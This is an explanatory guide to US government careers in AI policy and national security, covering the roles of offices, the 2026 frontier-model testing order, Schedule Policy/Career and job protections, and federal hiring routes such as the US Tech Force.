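# Government and civil service careers in AI policy and national security

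## How governments divide work on AI, and what a post consists of

Government careers in AI are paid jobs in the executive branch, which carries out the laws, rather than in the legislature or the courts. People in these jobs test AI models, write rules for the companies that build them, buy AI for armies and tax offices, track the work of foreign laboratories, or advise a president or prime minister on all of this. Some stay for their whole career, while others come from a company or university for a year or two and then go back.

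People are drawn to these jobs partly by the argument that they offer influence over AI. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that the US government may matter more than any other actor in how AI develops, so a well-placed official could do an unusual amount of good. The guide is partly advocacy, since 80,000 Hours wants its readers to take these jobs. But it starts from the observation that specific people in specific offices make AI policy, and that these offices have very different powers, which is true whether or not the argument about influence is right.

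A department is a large body headed by a cabinet minister (in the United States, a secretary). The US has fifteen departments. An agency has a narrower job and usually sits inside a department and answers to its head, though American officials also use the word loosely for any body in the executive branch, including departments. A regulator is an agency that can compel people or companies outside government to do something and penalise them if they refuse. For example, the US Department of Commerce contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is a regulator, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly is not.

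### Five kinds of office

Policy departments decide government policy. Their officials draft bills, propose spending and write instructions for the agencies beneath them, and the head of the department answers to the legislature for the results. The US has no department dedicated to AI, so the president decides which departments do the work. In 2026 much of it went to the Treasury, which now leads an effort to find and patch software flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them.

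Regulators enforce the law and have only the powers it gives them. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates and sues companies that deceive consumers or suppress competition. Neither has a general power to approve AI models. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed compulsory testing before release among the proposals in draft bills.

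A technical institute measures things and gives advice. The American one for AI is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small unit at NIST. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, companies voluntarily bring their most capable models to the centre for testing before release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with US car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. In AI, measurement and rule-making are separate, so an engineer who finds something alarming has to persuade somebody else to act on it.

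Defence and intelligence agencies are mainly users of AI. Their staff buy or build it for the agencies' own operations and study what rival states can do with it. The Congressional Research Service notes that, days after his June order on AI and cybersecurity, President Trump directed the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The agencies have recently begun testing models too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, took a key role in a new model-testing programme in the summer of 2026. A top official said the NSA wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

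The leader's office coordinates the rest of the government. In the United States this is the Executive Office of the President, which has about 2,000 people in more than twenty offices, by 80,000 Hours' count, and oversees an executive branch of about three million. White House staff cannot make law, but they can tell agencies what the president wants, settle disputes between them and decide whose papers reach the president. They can also set up new coordinating bodies very fast, sometimes before anyone has decided what those bodies may do. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The next day The News International pointed out in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that he had not said what powers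 it would have.

Research funding agencies fit this scheme badly, because their officials fund work that has not yet been done rather than writing rules or testing finished products. Most of these agencies belong to a parent department. According to 80,000 Hours, American departments and agencies together spend roughly $200 billion a year on research and development.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

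The "Super Intelligence" in CAISSI's name means artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling every executive department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The instruction applies to letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but not to statutes (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order defines SI as federal law already defines AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That definition includes spam filters, whereas in the industry "superintelligence", usually one word, means an intellect well beyond the human.

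*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Usage remains uneven. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Job notices have adopted the new term, and CAISSI's careers page lists "SI research engineers" among its staff. Anyone searching federal vacancies needs to use both terms, as well as both "Department of Defense" and "Department of War", the name used in presidential orders.

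### One dangerous model, office by office

By 2026 it was ordinary for a company to find, some weeks before releasing a model, that the model could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the administration's whole approach changed that April, when the developer Anthropic first released such a model, called Mythos. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which divides the work in some detail.

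Under this order, a company may offer the government access to a model, but officials may not demand it. If the company does offer, the government gets the model for up to 30 days before the company gives it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, jointly maintain a classified set of tests for hacking ability. NIST provides advice through the Commerce Department, as do the president's science adviser and the national cyber director from the White House.

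The director of the NSA decides only whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold. The label does not ban the model, and the same section of the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit, so the company remains free to release it.

Enforcement under the order therefore falls on parties other than the developer. CISA can issue binding directives that require civilian federal agencies to fix their own systems, and the attorney general can prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service lists ways this could fail: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. It also noted that the Treasury, which now had to lead the flaw-patching clearinghouse, had not specifically asked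 for money for it in the 2027 budget. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said in August that the voluntary framework was complete and on time.

Before that framework existed, another part of the government had already used compulsion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an official, reports that the government first asked Anthropic to hold back its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without success. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with financial penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no specific details of the concern and barred access for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic then switched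 the models off for all customers. The legal website Lawfare judged that the department was most likely relying on the export regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Commerce had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them.

Some commentators saw a plain contradiction. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the administration as promising no licensing regime for AI models and then moving to create one. That seems a fair description of the policy, but the legal position is less clear. The order disclaims only what its own section might authorise, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already hold by statute, so the Commerce Department did not need the order's permission to use export law.

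The episode also clearly shows the difference between measuring and enforcing. Anthropic said that the US government and the UK AISI had both helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the same department had tested the model and approved it for launch only days before its release. If that is right, the testers' favourable result did not stop officials with a different legal power from reaching a different decision.

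Outsiders notice coordination mainly when nobody has done it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that by the middle of that June, CISA had held full access to another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, for about a week but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

### What makes up a post

A post is a single job on an office's organisation chart, and it exists whether or not anyone holds it. Most civil services give each post a grade on a common scale, which sets the holder's rank and pay range, so officials can compare jobs across departments. Two posts with the same title and grade can still be very different jobs, and seven properties account for most of the difference.

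The law determines who may appoint someone to a post. This can be a president or a minister, but it is more often a manager some way below. The power to dismiss is separate, and the law may let a manager hire fairly freely but require reasons, notice and a right of appeal before that manager can fire anyone. Career civil servants and political appointees differ mainly in how they are appointed and dismissed. Agencies hire career civil servants on merit and expect to keep them when the government changes, while the elected leadership chooses political appointees, who normally leave with it. Senior posts can be insecure even in a technical body. CAISI's new director lost the job within days in April 2026, according to ABC News.

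A government post may be filled through open competition, a legal exemption from competition, or a secondment, in which the person works in one office while another body remains the employer. American agencies fill posts under a legal power that officials call the hiring authority, which accounts for much of the delay in hiring. 80,000 Hours warns applicants to federal agencies that they may wait months to hear anything.

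A security clearance is an official decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Some posts don't require one, but most in the White House do. The process can take from a few months to more than a year, so it often determines when a person can start.

Pay is the salary the grade allows, plus any supplement for scarce skills. For people coming from AI companies, it also makes sense to count what they must give up, such as shares.

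A post may end when the official retires, on a fixed date, when the administration leaves office, or when a secondee's home employer wants them back. A post with a fixed end date is called a term appointment.

The holder's decision powers cover acts that take effect on that person's own authority, such as refusing an export licence or awarding a grant, but not advice. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes formal powers, which rest on legal authority, from informal ones such as coordination and argument, and holds that the informal ones can matter as much or more. A job advertisement will usually state the grade and the clearance, but is much less likely to make clear what the holder can decide alone.

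The table applies the list to three invented posts. The engineer works at a technical institute and the adviser in a president's office. The programme manager works at a research funding agency, designing a programme and choosing who receives its funding.

| Property | Testing engineer | Policy adviser | Programme manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A team head at the institute | The president's chief of staff | The agency's director |
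| Who can dismiss | The institute, with reasons and a right of appeal | The president, at any time | The director, under the terms of the appointment |
| How the post is filled | Open competition | Personal choice, no competition | A special hiring authority for technical experts |
| Clearance | Secret | Top secret | Secret |
| Pay | Set by grade, plus a supplement for scarce skills | Set by the office, under a cap | Above the normal grades, still below industry |
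| When it ends | No fixed date | With the administration, at the latest | After four years |
| What the holder may decide | How to run a test and what the result was | Nothing alone; drafts advice and calls meetings | Which teams get money and which projects stop |

Of the adviser, the engineer and the programme manager, the adviser has the least formal power, with no authority to make binding decisions and no protection from dismissal. But the adviser may be present when officials debate whether to block a model, while the engineer who tested it probably will not be. The programme manager takes no part in that debate but can commit money without having to persuade those officials.

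Real posts combine these properties in more ways than the table shows. The adviser in the table is a political appointee, but 80,000 Hours estimates that only about a tenth of White House staff are, fewer than people tend to imagine. Most of the others are career civil servants, who must advance the policies of whichever president is in office and can expect to keep their jobs when the next one takes over.

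## Career officials, political appointees and the posts between them

In the United States, career officials hired on merit used to be protected from dismissal without a good reason, while the president's team could dismiss its own appointees at any time. Since June 2026, about 8,000 senior officials have held posts that combine features of both. Agencies hire them on merit and expect them to stay when the president changes, but can dismiss them at will. Some of these officials work on AI.

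### The American categories

Federal law divides most executive branch posts into three services, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. Agencies fill posts in the competitive service through open competition under the standard rules. The excepted service consists of posts that the law or the president has exempted from that competition, and it has seven schedules (A to E, G, and Policy/Career). The Senior Executive Service (SES) covers most managers above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Above these are the Senate-confirmed appointees, such as cabinet secretaries and the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security.

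The excepted service causes the most confusion because it includes both career staff and political appointees. A government lawyer hired under Schedule A may stay for thirty years. Schedules C and G are for political appointees, whose position resembles that of special advisers in Britain. Schedule C covers "confidential or policy-determining" posts. Trump added Schedule G in 2025 for "policy-making or policy-advocating" posts that are "normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition", in the words of the White House's *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service*. Applicants therefore can't tell how secure a job is from the phrase "excepted service" in a job notice.

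| Category | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | Expected to leave with the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive service | A manager in the agency, after open competition | The agency, for cause | Yes | No |
| Excepted service, career posts | A manager in the agency, under an exemption | The agency, for cause, once a trial period is over | Usually | No |
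| SES, career | The agency, after a panel approves the candidate's qualifications | The agency, for misconduct; poor performers can drop to a lower post | For misconduct | No |
| SES, non-career | The agency head, with White House approval | The agency head, at will | No | Yes |
| Senate-confirmed | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, nearly always at will | No | Yes |
| Schedules C and G | The agency head, after White House review | The agency head, at will | Almost never | Yes |
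| Schedule Policy/Career | A manager in the agency, on merit | The agency, at will | No | No |

### What removal protection consists of

Most American workers are employed at will. *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026) cites the lawyers' maxim that an employer can fire such workers for any reason or no reason, except an illegal one. Candela is a former Justice Department lawyer who is appealing against dismissal, so the article takes a side, but its account of the ordinary rules is standard.

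Under those rules, an agency that wants to dismiss a protected employee for misconduct must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons. The employee can reply before a manager decides. A dismissed employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), where an administrative judge hears the case and the agency has to prove its charges. Either side can then ask the board's members to review the result, and an employee who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. For poor work, the agency can use a separate procedure that requires it to give the employee a chance to improve first.

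The board is now less independent than this description suggests. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. The next day the court refused to hear the case of an MSPB member whom Trump had fired, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Anyone who receives a layoff notice on or after 2 September 2026 appeals to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) instead of the board, according to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*. OPM also writes the layoff rules.

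### Schedule Policy/Career, from 2020 to 2026

The new schedule relies on an exception in the civil service statutes that removes the right of appeal from posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". For decades governments applied the phrase to political appointees. On 21 October 2020 President Trump signed an order creating "Schedule F", which applied it to career staff as well. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, before it had much effect, and in 2024 OPM issued a rule confining the phrase to political posts.

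Trump restored the 2020 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. OPM then had to undo its own 2024 rule. The replacement, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), appeared on 6 February and took effect on 9 March. About 94 per cent of the 40,500 public comments opposed it. OPM estimated that some 50,000 employees would move into the new category, but the rule did not reclassify any posts because it left that choice to the president.

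He made that choice on 3 June, in Executive Order 14410. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted over 4,800 positions in 54 agencies in the order's 229-page appendix. These cover about 8,000 people, since several employees can share one position description. OPM's director said 97 per cent of the positions were at GS-15 or above. The appendix lists 137 positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, but only 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has over 74,000.

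The list includes AI posts at several agencies. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) names the chief data and AI officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, and a special projects lead in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It also covers export policy analysts at several levels of seniority in the Bureau of Industry and Security. The entries for NIST, which houses the testing centre then called CAISI and now CAISSI, are all policy advisers, with no testing engineers. Technical jobs can be listed too, though, as Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians among the entries for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

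In June an official said there were no plans to move more job titles, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. But the administration later extended the schedule at the State Department. Bednar had expected the list to grow. He thinks the administration began with senior supervisors because they fit the statutory phrase best, and that it hoped to win in court on that basis and then move posts with a weaker link to policy.

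### A GS-15 policy lead in the new schedule

A hypothetical official joined the Commerce Department through open competition in 2019, rose to GS-15 and now leads its policy work on AI chip exports. The June order lists this official's post. *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from OPM's director, dates the move of every listed post to 3 June and gives agencies seven days to notify the staff concerned. The official could have been an at-will employee for most of a week without knowing it, and has no right to appeal against the move.

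Much of the job stays the same. According to OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations*, the lead keeps the same pay scale and benefits, and the agency may not demand a pledge of personal or political loyalty. Discrimination law still applies, and the agency must still follow the usual layoff procedures. The lead also keeps "competitive status", the right to move to a competitive service post without competing again, and so can return to protected employment if another office offers a job. The June order also adds a separate bonus pool for people in the schedule.

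Suppose the lead writes a memo arguing that a plan to relax chip export controls would help a foreign military, and the political appointee in charge wants to dismiss the lead. Before June, the appointee would have had to propose the dismissal in writing and defend it before an administrative judge, and giving unwelcome advice is not misconduct. Now the agency can dismiss the lead the same day without offering a chance to improve or reply, and the lead cannot appeal to the MSPB. If the agency cites poor performance or misconduct in the written notice, the lead also loses severance pay.

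OPM denies that this allows dismissal for any reason at all, because each agency must adopt rules against political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. For most employees, the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, investigates complaints of retaliation. Complaints from people in the new schedule now go instead to their own agency's general counsel (Wagner 2026), who is the lawyer for the leadership that ordered the dismissal.

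The lead can still report wrongdoing to an inspector general, but that would not help much here. American whistleblower law protects people who disclose things like lawbreaking, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety. It mostly doesn't cover disagreements about lawful policy, so it probably wouldn't cover the memo on chip exports. The requirement of a good reason for dismissal used to protect officials who gave frank policy advice, but the new schedule has removed it.

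The lead is still a career civil servant on the usual definition, since the agency hired the lead on merit and expects the lead to stay under the next president. But that expectation is now a custom. A new administration of either party could remove everyone in the schedule within days if it could show that its grounds were not political, or if nobody could prove that they were.

### The lawsuits, and dismissals under Article II

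Several unions and advocacy groups have sued over the schedule. The National Treasury Employees Union filed its case on the day of the January 2025 order, but the court put it on hold until the president had moved posts into the schedule. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four unions filed another case in Maryland. The parties dispute whether the statutory phrase can cover career staff at all. The plaintiffs also argue that a tenured employee has a property interest in the job, so due process requires notice and a hearing before the government can take it away.

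The government argues that Congress gave the president power to make "necessary" exceptions to the competitive service, and that he, unlike an agency, does not have to consult the public or justify his choice under administrative law. That is why the 2026 rule left the choice of posts to him. The plaintiffs can cite an earlier appeals court decision that struck down a transfer of posts out of the competitive service because OPM had not shown it to be necessary. Bednar finds the constitutional objections serious but expects the Supreme Court to be hostile to them.

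A separate set of cases could matter more because they affect people outside the schedule. Since 2025 the administration has sent some career employees termination letters that allege no fault and cite only Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president. It fired Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two immigration judges at the Justice Department, in this way. An MSPB administrative judge ruled for them in August 2025. On 20 March 2026 the board reversed that ruling because it found that they were "inferior officers", whom Article II allows the president to fire, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026). In June the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear their appeal, which is unusual because federal appeals courts normally sit in panels of three.

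Other courts have since ruled against the administration. In October Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, held that Article II firings violate both the separation of powers and civil service law, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. On 10 November the appeals court in Washington blocked the dismissal of the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Writing for the court in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) said that Congress could lawfully require an advisory board's approval to fire him. Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, a commentary by a lawyer for fired employees, treats Furman's decision and a similar one as a direct challenge to the administration's theory. On 4 December Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another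 judge had allowed an immigration judge's challenge to go ahead.

None of these rulings decides whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful, and the question of Article II firings also remains open. The Federal Circuit's decision will matter most to ordinary staff because that court hears most appeals from the MSPB.

Job security in AI posts depends heavily on whether the holder is an officer or an employee. Courts have generally called someone an officer if they hold a continuing office and exercise significant authority under federal law. By that standard, an official who can refuse an export licence looks more like an officer than does an engineer who runs tests and reports the results. If courts accept the administration's theory, the officials with the most decision-making power would be the easiest to remove, whatever schedule their posts are in.

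### Responsiveness against expertise

Supporters of the schedule argue that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that he can only do so through subordinates. Hardly anyone disputes this. They also argue that some career officials obstruct the programme. OPM's proposed rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2025), accepts that most employees do their jobs faithfully but calls it "well documented" that many use their positions to advance their own politics. This second claim is harder to assess, since an official who warns that a policy is illegal or won't work can look obstructive to a minister who wants to act quickly.

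Another argument for the change is that the old rules made it too hard to dismiss anyone. The June order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. OPM adds that the health department, with 90,000 staff, removed 5, 4 and 7 tenured employees for poor performance in three successive years, or about one in 17,000 a year. The figure leaves out people who resigned because they expected to be dismissed, and the surveys measure what supervisors believe, not what happens when they try to remove someone. Even so, dismissing a weak performer was probably slow enough to deter many managers.

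The last step in the argument is that at-will dismissal will solve the problem without bringing back patronage, the practice of giving jobs to party supporters. OPM supports this with a good historical argument. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which ended patronage for much of the service, introduced merit hiring but left most employees with no right to appeal against dismissal. The reformers reasoned that a president has little to gain from firing people if he cannot give their jobs to his friends. This holds if patronage is the only worry, but merit hiring gives much less protection to an official whom the leadership wants to silence, because firing the official achieves that even if the post stays empty.

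Critics mainly worry that officials will be less likely to tell ministers unwelcome things if they can lose their jobs for it. They argue that ministers need frank advisers who know the subject, and that specialists will be less willing to join or stay on such terms. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, warned in *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM’s New Schedule Policy/Career* of political pressure on specialised technical staff. Bednar points out that many of the listed positions deal with budgets, procurement and personnel rather than policy. That does not fit the official rationale well, though controlling budgets and personnel is also an effective way to control an agency's other work.

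The disagreement is mainly about how agencies will use the power. If they dismiss a few hundred people who do poor work, the supporters will have been largely right. But even a few dismissals for candid advice could do a lot of damage, because everyone else in the schedule would notice. The resulting fear would be hard to measure, because nobody records the memos that officials decide not to write.

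### What the studies found

The best-known comparison of appointees and career managers is David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007). It used scores from 0 to 100 that the Bush administration's budget office had given to about 600 federal programmes for things like planning, management and results. After adjustment for differences between the programmes, those under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored around five points lower than those under career chiefs. The appointees had more education on average and more varied experience outside government. But programmes tended to score higher when their chiefs had more experience in the bureau and longer tenure, and career chiefs had more of both.

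This is a correlation, and presidents may well send appointees to the bureaus that are hardest to run. But a Republican White House produced the scores, so hostility to its own appointees is an unlikely explanation. The study is most relevant to who should run an established office. It is weaker evidence about AI bodies, where nobody has twenty years' experience in the bureau and recent work at an AI company may be more useful than outside experience was in the programmes Lewis studied.

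In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to see whether each official belonged to the president's party. They found that turnover among political appointees rose and fell with changes of president, but they found no such cycle among career staff. As a result, large numbers of career officials were always working for a president of the other party.

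To see whether this affected their work, the three economists studied procurement officers, who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer before and after a change of president, so the results can't be explained by one party's supporters being better at the job. When the president belonged to the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were higher by about 8 per cent of the average overrun. This is a small effect. If contracts ran over budget by 10 per cent on average, those managed by an officer from the other party would run over by about 10.8 per cent.

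Both sides can use this result. It suggests that a mismatch between officials and their leaders is costly, as supporters of the schedule say. But the authors attribute the cost to lower morale rather than sabotage, and it is far from obvious that making people easier to fire would raise their morale. The finding applies most directly to officials who buy AI systems. Applying it to policy advisers is a stretch because their work has no budget to overrun, although they could lose motivation too.

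Neither study included anyone in a post like the new ones, which combine career hiring with an appointee's lack of job security. Evidence about these posts will have to come from the 8,000 people who now hold them.

### Choosing between the tracks

The clearest difference between career and political posts is how long they can last. The current presidential term ends on 20 January 2029. A person who takes a Schedule C or G post in early 2027 can count on two years at most, and any appointee can lose the job sooner. A career official can work under several presidents, which helps with slow work such as writing technical standards. Career officials have less security as they become more senior, though, and a prominent role in AI can also make a job less secure. Collin Burns, for example, lost the directorship of CAISI within days of taking it.

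Appointees usually get closer to the people who make decisions, because the leadership picked them, trusts them and can speak frankly in front of them. But they are also identified with one party, so an AI specialist who served one president as an appointee may have to stay out of government under the next. Career officials gain access through their expertise, and have to earn the trust of each new set of leaders. They must also carry out policies they dislike, so the career track probably doesn't suit someone who could only bear to work on AI policy under one party.

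Schedule Policy/Career makes this choice less clear-cut. A GS-15 post in the schedule offers roughly the security of a political job without the political access, although the holder isn't expected to leave in 2029 and has the right to move back to a protected post. People who want a long career in government now have a reason to hesitate before seeking promotion to the top grade. Under OPM's guidance, job notices should state whether a post is in the schedule. The June order also lists posts by position description number, so an applicant can ask the agency for the number and look it up.

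## How a civil service post is filled and how long it takes

The US government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, an August 2026 blog post by Adam Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The official target was still 80 days. Applicants for AI posts often wait longer than average, partly because many of these posts require a security clearance.

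### A standard hire, step by step

Suppose a Commerce Department team wants to hire a data scientist through the competitive service to test AI models. Under an order that President Trump signed in October 2025, a committee in each agency must first approve every vacancy. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) puts the department's second-in-command on that committee. The order exempts posts in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, so an intelligence agency may avoid this step. The manager then needs a job analysis, which sets out the job's tasks and the skills they require. An agency can reuse an old analysis for a familiar job, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), it should do a new one for a job unlike any other it has. The model-testing job may well need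 a new one.

The agency posts a notice on USAJOBS, the federal vacancies site. After the closing date, its personnel staff check whether each applicant is eligible, which for most posts means being a US citizen, and whether the résumé meets the minimum qualifications in the notice. The staff are rarely data scientists, so they may reject a good candidate who describes the right experience in the wrong terms. Applicants also have less room to explain their experience, because USAJOBS recently cut résumés to two pages, according to the recruitment software company Joveo.

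Job notices for posts at GS-5 and above, which include most professional jobs, now have four essay questions. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. OPM makes the answers optional and unscored and limits each to 200 words. Applicants must certify that they wrote them without using a consultant or AI. Managers and the agency's leadership can still read the answers, so it is hard to know how much leaving them blank might hurt an applicant's chances.

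Agencies then assess the applicants. In 90 per cent of competitive job announcements open to the public, they used to rely solely on a résumé review and a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). This method rewards applicants who rate themselves highly. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, stopped agencies from ranking applicants on these self-ratings. Agencies must now use at least one technical or alternative assessment, such as a work sample or a structured interview.

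The agency then ranks the applicants who pass. From 2010, agencies sorted them into broad groups such as "best qualified". A September 2025 rule introduced the "rule of many", under which the agency sets a cut-off score and sends the hiring manager the candidates above it.

Veterans' preference also applies at this stage. According to a FedScoop commentary, older scoring systems gave veterans five or ten extra points, while the system of broad groups puts them ahead of everyone else in the same group. The manager can choose only from the resulting list, called a certificate, and normally can't pass over a veteran for a lower-ranked non-veteran.

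After interviews, the agency makes a tentative offer, which depends on a background check and, for some posts, a security clearance. Once the candidate passes, the agency confirms the offer and a start date. In the last stage, onboarding, the new employee joins the payroll and gets accounts and equipment.

### What the 87 days include

OPM counts hiring time from when the agency confirms the manager's need to hire and opens the case in its system. According to OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*, it collects two averages, one up to the day the candidate accepts a tentative offer and one up to the first day at work. Starr does not specify which average the 87 days refers to or what period it covers. It is probably the longer one, because the comparable average for 2024 was 101 days, which the Federation of American Scientists splits into 55 days up to acceptance and 46 from acceptance to the start.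 If so, federal hiring has become about two weeks faster.

In the 2024 figures, nearly half of the hiring time comes after the candidate accepts the offer. The figures exclude any time the manager spends finding the money and arguing for the post before the hiring process starts. They also cover only completed hires, so the months applicants spend waiting on searches that are later abandoned don't affect the average.

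### Shorter routes

Agencies can skip some of these steps by using a different hiring authority. When candidates are scarce, direct-hire authority lets an agency hire anyone qualified without ranking the applicants. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) reported that OPM granted this authority for certain AI jobs across the government around the start of 2024, along with temporary appointments under Schedule A. Schedule A appointments are in the excepted service, so they do not require the usual rating and ranking either.

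People who have completed certain programmes, such as the Peace Corps or a Fulbright scholarship, have non-competitive eligibility, which means they can be hired into a competitive service job without competing against the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that this eligibility usually lasts one to three years, and that the person must still meet the qualifications for the job.

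| Step | Standard competition | Direct hire | Schedule A | Non-competitive eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Yes | Yes | Not usually required | Not required |
| Check of qualifications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking against other applicants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Veterans' preference | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Background check and onboarding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

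All of these routes save time before the offer, but they don't shorten the 46 days after it, and the manager still needs approval and money before starting to hire. Kupor's guidance also calls for agencies to assess candidates' skills when they use direct hire. Some managers never use the shorter routes because they haven't heard of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 26 per cent of hiring managers in 2024 did not know what flexibilities they had.

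### The US Tech Force

The largest recent test of a shorter route is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched on 15 December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. The goal was 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March. OPM advertises the jobs and tests applicants centrally, then places successful applicants on shared certificates, which are lists from which many agencies can hire. Agencies appoint their hires under Schedule A and pay them from their own budgets. Most of the work is modernising the government's own computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the programme's published materials put less weight on evaluating advanced AI models, although such work would fit its aims.

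OPM released the first two lists of candidates in March 2026, after the candidates had passed a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview (Federal News Network, 2026). The first recruit started work at OPM in early May, about twenty weeks after Tech Force launched. By the end of May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 to be at work in June, but the June figure he gave in FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* was about 60.

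Hiring picked up after that. On 17 November Kupor said "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About twenty people a week started work between late May and mid-November, but the programme was only halfway to its goal after eleven months.

*Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) reports 911 names on the three Tech Force lists at the beginning of June, so a shortage of candidates does not explain the slow start. Kupor asks agencies to work with OPM on the obstacles to quick selection: finding interview panelists, classifying jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks and having the capacity to onboard new hires. Most of these are the agencies' responsibility, and they come after OPM has tested the candidates.

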